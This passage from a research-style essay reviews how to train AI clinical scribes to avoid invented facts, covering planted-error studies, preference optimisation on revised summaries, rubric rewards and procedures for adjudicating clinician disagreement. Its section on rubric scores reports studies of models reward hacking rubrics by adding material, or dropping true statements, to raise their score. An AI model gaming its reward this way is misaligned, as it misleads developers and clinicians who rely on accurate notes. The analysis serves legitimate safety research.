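The paper also cites a study by Biro and colleagues that planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements. These rates are among the closest figures we have to q for clinicians, and both are below the 36% at which raters in the simple model begin to favour the faithful note. Clinicians who had to copy a supporting line for each statement might catch more, but the study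 didn't test that rule, and it used messages rather than notes.

### Training on corrected summaries

In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to train models on errors without asking clinicians to find them. They had ChatGPT add false or irrelevant content to hospital discharge instructions and remove important content, then used DPO to train Llama 2 and GPT-2 to prefer the originals. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, factuality rose by 4.7% and 8% on the paper's measure, and human raters also preferred the new outputs for factuality.

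The gains were small, and the training signal had two weaknesses. ChatGPT chose the errors, so the models were trained to avoid mistakes that may differ from their own. The two medical students who checked ChatGPT's edits also agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.38.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from a model's own errors. Llama 3.1 read an account of a patient's hospital stay and wrote a summary for the patient. An automated detector marked unsupported passages, and the model revised them until the detector found no more or a limit was reached. Each original was then paired with its revision for DPO, with the revision as the preferred version.

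Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted the errors. Two of them marked every summary and then resolved their differences.

| Method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on the revised pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |
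| Imitating clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Revision with a detector reduced errors by 24%, and training reduced them by 48%. All of the reduction from training was in unsupported facts, which fell by two-thirds, while contradicted facts stayed at eight. The training pairs came from a different detector, MedCat, which matches medical terms in the summary to terms in the source. Revision with MedCat had left only one contradiction, so the trained model still made errors of a kind that the revisions had corrected.

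This is the most direct evidence here that preference training can reduce invented facts in clinical text. Clinicians counted the errors, so the result doesn't depend on the detector that supplied the training signal. But the counts are small. If errors occurred independently, chance would produce a gap as large as 29 to 22 about 40% of the time, and one as large as 29 to 15 about 5% of the time. The researchers also report the best version of their method, which may overstate its benefit. One clinician found that errors fell from 26 to 13 with one smaller model and from 15 to 13 with another.

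The clinicians didn't count omissions. A model can avoid unsupported statements by writing less, and Seethakantha and colleagues cite earlier work in which revision and training removed important content while the text stayed fluent. Clinicians' relevance ratings for their own trained model rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so it probably avoided the worst omissions. Ruling out omissions would require checking the summaries against a list of expected facts.

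Imitating clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, even though those summaries were presumably accurate. The clinicians who wrote them could consult more of the patient's record than the model was given, so a model that imitates them probably learns to include details whether or not its source contains them. Mishra's preferred examples were also hospital-written instructions, so they may have taught the same habit. A developer who trains a scribe on doctors' notes has to check that the recordings support the notes, because a doctor may write "chest clear" after an examination that nobody described aloud.

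### Training on rubric scores

A developer can also use the rubric's score directly as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed this for fields where a program can't check the final answer. Medical researchers have often used HealthBench for such training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 examples and tested them on the other 1,000. That test can show that a model has learned to satisfy HealthBench's kind of criteria, but it can't reveal an invented fact that the criteria in both sets overlook.

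Models can also learn to exploit a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in medical training runs. In the paper's own rubrics, 90.2% of criteria rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded its absence. In HealthBench, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. The patterns found with the paper's own rubrics also appeared on HealthBench, but more weakly, which the paper describes as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. It didn't vary the balance alone, so the cause remains uncertain.

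A rubric that gives points mostly for what a note includes encourages a scribe to add material. As with the muffled dose, deducting points for invented facts deters them only if the deduction is large enough to offset those the grader misses.

A gate that sets a failed note's score to zero can instead make a scribe terse. Take a note that would earn 20 points, and suppose that one more statement would earn another point but has a probability p of failing the note. Adding the statement pays only if

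$$(1-p) \times 21 > 20, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

If the grader fails a note for an invented finding 25% of the time, the scribe scores higher by leaving such findings out. But if the grader also wrongly rejects 6% of true statements, the scribe scores higher by leaving those out too. Before training, a developer should therefore measure both rates on notes with planted errors, separately for each class of critical information, because a grader that rarely rejects true symptoms may still reject many true doses.

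## Keeping adjudicated disagreement in the preference data

Even with the transcript and a clear rubric, clinicians will sometimes disagree about which of two notes is better. One of them may have missed an invented finding, in which case someone should correct that vote. But they may also want different kinds of note. Both votes may then be right, and a developer who discards one loses information about what clinicians want.

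### Why contested pairs disappear

Most training methods need a winner for every pair, so developers usually settle a split vote by majority or drop the pair. The published version of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's set of about 10,000 comparisons, leaves out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings and restored those pairs, which brought the set to about 12,000.

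Many disagreements never reach the data. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) notes that often more than 90% of the examples in a dataset have only one labeler each. Raters may also hide their doubts. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes crowd workers who lose pay when they depart from the expected answer and so learn to give the answer the client seems to want. Such a rater has a reason not to flag an invented finding that nobody else has mentioned.

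In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had six eye doctors grade photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease. The doctors disagreed more often about images that turned out to show disease serious enough for a referral, so dropping the contested images would have removed a disproportionate share of the patients who needed one. Elhassan and colleagues similarly argue that in clinical AI, experts often agree least on the cases that matter most for safety.

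### A missed error or a difference of judgement

Suppose five clinicians compare notes B and C of the cough call, and three choose B. One of the other two then points to the line where the doctor says she can't examine the man's chest. The three who chose B should change their votes, even though they were the majority.

Suppose the same five compare notes A and C. Three prefer C because it has the fuller history, and two prefer A because they can take it in at a glance. All five have read the transcript and agree on the facts. If the clinic treats A's missing follow-up advice as a moderate omission, both notes pass the gate. More checking won't prove either group wrong, because they want the note for different purposes.

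Both votes are 3–2, and a dataset that stores only the votes can't tell them apart.

Sometimes the raters agree on the facts but interpret the rules differently. For example, they might disagree about how serious A's missing advice is. Whoever maintains the rules should then settle the question for all such notes, because another vote on this pair would leave the next panel with the same problem.

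### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in two similar preference datasets, HelpSteer2, with three to five raters per pair, and MultiPref, with four. Raters disagreed on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded possible causes. A pair could have several. The table omits disputes about refusals.

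| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. That's convincing for the chatbot questions they studied, but clinical notes could be different. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, so if they overlooked an invented fact themselves, they would have attributed the disagreement to length or formatting. They also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

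To study disagreement in medical text, Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers how two terms in a sentence were related, for example whether a drug treats a disease. Workers agreed completely on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, which implies but doesn't state that antibiotics treat typhus. The researchers kept the count for every possible answer, rather than choosing one as correct, and used the spread to measure how clear the sentence was. They needed about 15 workers per sentence to get a stable pattern.

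Their medical experts were far more likely than the crowd to mark a relation that they knew to be true but the sentence didn't state. One sentence said only that a physician had been the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, and the experts marked haemophilia as the cause. The crowd read more literally and marked nothing. A clinician comparing notes could make the same mistake and accept "chest clear" because most people with a ten-day cough have a clear chest.

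A chest examination either happened or didn't, whatever raters agree on, so Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and depends mostly on consensus. Even they don't keep every dissenting opinion. They label a worker as low quality if that worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agrees with anyone else. If only one rater in a group checks the transcript, that rater could fit this description.

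### What discussion adds to a vote

Krause and colleagues compared a majority vote with a decision reached by discussion. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they settled on one grade.

Individual specialists found between 74% and 82% of the 210 images that the group finally graded as moderate or worse. Majority voting raised this to 88% but still missed 25 images. The majority had graded 22 of those 25 as having no disease. In most of these cases, one specialist had presumably seen something that two colleagues missed. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 images, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

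The study treats the final grade as correct, so it can't show that the discussion always reached the right one. But the kinds of error suggest that the voters had often missed something visible. Krause and colleagues also compared the final grades with a majority vote by three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist reviewed the 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% were disagreements about whether a mark was a sign of disease or a flaw in the image, such as dust on the lens.

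Other disagreements came from imprecise rules. The official definitions didn't settle, for instance, whether an image with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disputes ended once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions. Aroyo and Welty are more sceptical of detailed guidelines, which in their experience raise agreement by pushing people into choices they don't believe in. A rule that a planned test doesn't count as completed would correct mistakes, but a rule that the shorter note always wins would only hide a difference of opinion.

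The choice of labels also affected whether the developers could tell that their software had improved. When they gave their grading program sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease barely rose when measured against the specialists' majority votes, but it rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect, when measured against the grades reached by discussion. The majority had probably missed some of the same small signs that the program missed in the less sharp images. A scribe developer who tests against majority votes could similarly fail to notice that a new version invents fewer examinations.

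Even experts with the same evidence do not always settle their disagreements through discussion. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 sleep technologists worked in groups of three to classify 10,349 30-second segments of sleep recordings. The groups initially disagreed on 44% of the segments. After three rounds of review, in which the experts had to cite written rules for their decisions, 37% of those disagreements remained, or 16% of all segments.

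### Weighting raters by competence

A developer can also try to improve the vote without discussion by using a statistical model such as MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). MACE estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of all the raters' labels and infers the most probable true label for each case. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) applied it to 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays. Three medical students had judged each answer.

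| Problem with the answer | Individual judgements | Majority vote | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's record refutes a statement | 7.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| It gives wrong or contradictory general knowledge | 3.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The majority vote removes warnings that only one student gave, and MACE seems to have restored many of them. That could be an advantage if the lone students were right, but the counts don't show whether they were. The method mattered less for ranking the 28 AI systems, since MACE rankings agreed well with rankings based on the students' summed scores. It matters much more in training, where a developer uses the label on each answer.

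MACE also assumes that every case has one true label. Given the votes on notes A and C, it would treat the two clinicians who prefer A as probably mistaken. If they often prefer brief notes, it would give them less weight on other pairs too, including one where they spot an invented allergy. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. And since MACE estimates reliability from the raters' answers alone, raters who miss the same kinds of error can make a careful colleague look unreliable. It would be safer to weight raters by how many planted errors each one catches, and to use the weights only for questions that the transcript can answer.

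### An adjudication procedure

The steps below combine the draft policy with methods from these studies. They apply to pairs that at least three raters have judged.

1. **Independent votes.** Each rater checks both notes against the source, cites the supporting lines and votes without seeing anyone else's answer.
2. **Evidence check.** If any rater has flagged a critical statement, all of them look at it beside the source and decide whether the source supports it. A note with a confirmed major error fails, however many votes it had.
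3. **Discussion.** If both notes pass but the votes differ, the raters exchange written reasons under pseudonyms, for at most two rounds.
4. **Second votes.** Each rater votes again in private and gives a reason. "Cannot be resolved" is one of the options.
5. **Outcome.** The panel records one of the results in the table, along with the minority's reason.

| Outcome | When it applies | Training label |
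|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The source shows that some raters missed or misread something | The winner after the correction |
| Tie | Both notes pass and raters find them about equally good | 0.5 |
| Unresolved | Both notes pass and raters still prefer different ones | The split, such as 0.6 |

Under the draft policy, if both notes fail the evidence check, the pair is marked "both unacceptable" and gets no preference label. If all the raters agree on one note after discussion, the developer has to check why votes changed. A rater who changes a vote after seeing a new source line has corrected it. A rater who cites nothing new may have agreed only because the others did, and the developer should then calculate the split from the first votes.

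Several of these steps come from an experiment with crowd workers. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) put people in groups of three to discuss whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence said that someone had lived or died in a place. Workers highlighted their evidence before the discussion. They cast their second votes without seeing one another's, which made tactical voting harder, and they could choose "irresolvable" if they saw no right answer. Anyone with few disputed cases got extra cases to classify, so nobody could finish early by guessing the popular answer.

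Groups in this experiment were less likely to settle a case when members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. They were more likely to settle it when one member wrote much more than another. Perhaps that person had the better argument, but some groups may have given in to the most persistent member, which is another reason to keep the first votes.

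### What to store

Most published datasets contain only the final label. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examined a set of expert judgements about drugs and diseases for which the earlier annotations were still available. Of 298 annotations that at least two experts had supported, 51 were missing from the final version, presumably because somebody had removed them in a last revision. A user of the final version could not have found out why.

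The record for notes A and C might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and policy | Recording and transcript, no earlier records; policy version 3 |
| First votes | C, C, C, A, A, each with the rater's pseudonym and confidence |
| Evidence | The source line for each critical statement; none disputed |
| Gate | Both notes pass |
| Cause of disagreement | Length and detail |
| Discussion | Full text |
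| Second votes | C, C, C, A, A, each with a reason |
| Outcome | Unresolved |
| Minority reason | "You can see at a glance that nobody examined him." |
| Training label | 0.6 for C |

Raters could pick the cause of a disagreement from a fixed list. Schaekermann and colleagues offered their crowd workers six options: a vague definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, and personal taste. If raters often pick "an easily missed detail" in disputes about doses, the developer knows what to add to their training. If they often pick "a vague definition", the developer needs to add a sentence to the policy to clarify it.

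Pseudonyms let a developer follow one rater across many pairs and see, for example, that the same two people always prefer brief notes. Munir and colleagues describe models that use such records to predict how different raters would label a case. A clinic could use the same information to offer doctors a choice between brief and full notes.

The discussions are also useful for training new raters. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care workers saw which difficult cases they had labelled wrongly. Those who could also read the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better.

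### What a 3–2 split should teach the reward model

Let d be the score of note C minus the score of note A, and let s be the share of raters who prefer C. The loss for a soft label is

$$-s \log \sigma(d) - (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is σ(d) − s, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the actual share:

$$\sigma(d) = s, \quad \text{or} \quad d = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

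With three votes out of five, s is 0.6 and the best gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A hard label records C as the winner and sets s to 1, so the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every gap. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly.

| Score gap d | Predicted share for C | Slope with soft label 0.6 | Slope with hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.10 | −0.50 |
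| 0.41 | 60% | 0 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | +0.38 | −0.02 |

In practice, other comparisons and the length of training limit the gap. But the model cannot learn from the hard label that two of the five clinicians preferred the other note.

Training on all five votes as separate comparisons has the same effect as using a soft label, because the five losses add up to five times the soft-label loss. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry models. Training on every vote made the models less certain overall. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability they gave to their preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%. But this didn't help identify disputed pairs, which should have smaller score gaps than agreed ones. Using small gaps to pick them out worked slightly worse than guessing.

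Soft labels give the right target for pairs that people have rated, but they don't ensure that the model will recognise a contested pair it hasn't seen. An automated judge has the same problem. The one Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed, so using it to break ties would impose a winner on most disputed pairs.

A soft label also doesn't guarantee variety in the notes a scribe writes. Suppose the frozen copy is equally likely to write a note like A or one like C. Under the exact solution for training, a gap of ln(1.5) multiplies the odds of C by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The trained model then writes notes like C 69% of the time with β at 0.5, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. At the lower setting, the clinicians who wanted brief notes hardly ever get one. A setting that lets each clinician choose the kind of note would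 serve them better than a more precise label.

### Ties and spreads of opinion

A soft label of 0.5 can mean that every rater found the notes equally good, or that half strongly preferred each one. A reward model that predicts ties can use more of this information. In a version of the Bradley–Terry model that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

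where ν is a number, estimated from the data, that is larger when raters call more ties. With ν at 1, two equally good notes tie a third of the time. At a gap of 2, they tie 24% of the time, the better note wins 67% and the worse one wins 9%. Ties therefore teach the model that two scores are close, and the developer no longer has to discard them.

But this model has only one gap for each pair. If ten raters split five against five and none calls a tie, its best fit is a gap of zero, where it predicts the most ties.

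Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to predict an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer. The difference between two answers then follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ allows for raters who judge similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Two pairs with the same average scores can then look very different:

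| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for either | Strong preference for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In both rows, the two notes have equal average scores. Raters in the first row mostly don't mind which note they get, while nearly half of those in the second feel strongly.

This model predicted raters' choices about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and was better at finding disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one that raters agreed on, it would rank the disputed one as more contested about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. A second model, which predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These modest results might be enough to help a developer choose which new pairs to send to several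 raters, but the models would still rank many pairs wrongly.

A wide spread is also ambiguous, because raters may differ in taste or some may have missed an error. A model trained on unadjudicated votes will learn to predict both kinds of split without distinguishing them.

### Cost, seniority and surviving mistakes

Adjudication takes expert time, but for clinical notes the first check would take most of the time. Suppose three clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 pairs, which takes 500 hours. If they disagree on 39% of pairs, as MultiPref's raters did, and each clinician spends another five minutes on each dispute, the discussions add about 98 hours, or a fifth. The clinicians could also discuss disputes remotely. In the sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues found it impractical to hold group meetings of experts on a large scale, so the experts reviewed the disputes in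 turn and in their own time.

A developer doesn't have to adjudicate everything. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 0.22% of the images they used to develop their program, and used that set to choose the program's settings. They credit the adjudicated set with a significant improvement, but they also changed the training data and the program's design, so it isn't clear how much adjudication contributed. For a scribe, it would make sense to adjudicate the test set first, because errors there can mislead the developer about every later version.

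Senior raters may have too much influence on a discussion. When Schaekermann's team watched sleep technologists settle disputes in person, the group sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. The same happened by video, so the final system used text and hid everyone's identity and background. Some medical projects rely on seniority deliberately. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a separate senior specialist decided if two specialists still disagreed after grading an image three times each. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* hid the readers' identities and settled remaining disagreements by majority vote.

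Both methods produce a single answer, which is reasonable when the question is whether an image shows disease. A senior clinician could likewise decide whether missing follow-up advice is a major omission, because the policy needs one rule. But seniority doesn't make a preference for longer notes correct, so the senior clinician's vote between A and C should count once, like everyone else's.

The most serious objection to soft labels is that they preserve plain mistakes. If three of five raters miss the invented examination and choose note B over note C, a soft label still rewards the invention, though less than a hard label would. The evidence check therefore comes before the discussion and the soft label.

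The procedure can also miss an error that nobody flags. In the earlier example, every rater catches the same 20% of inventions and misses the rest. Five raters would unanimously choose the note with the invented fact in about 19% of pairs, and the faithful note in about 16%. More than half of the unanimous votes would be wrong, and none would lead to a discussion. Adjudicators therefore also need to check a random sample of unanimous pairs against the source, including some with planted inventions to measure how many they still miss.
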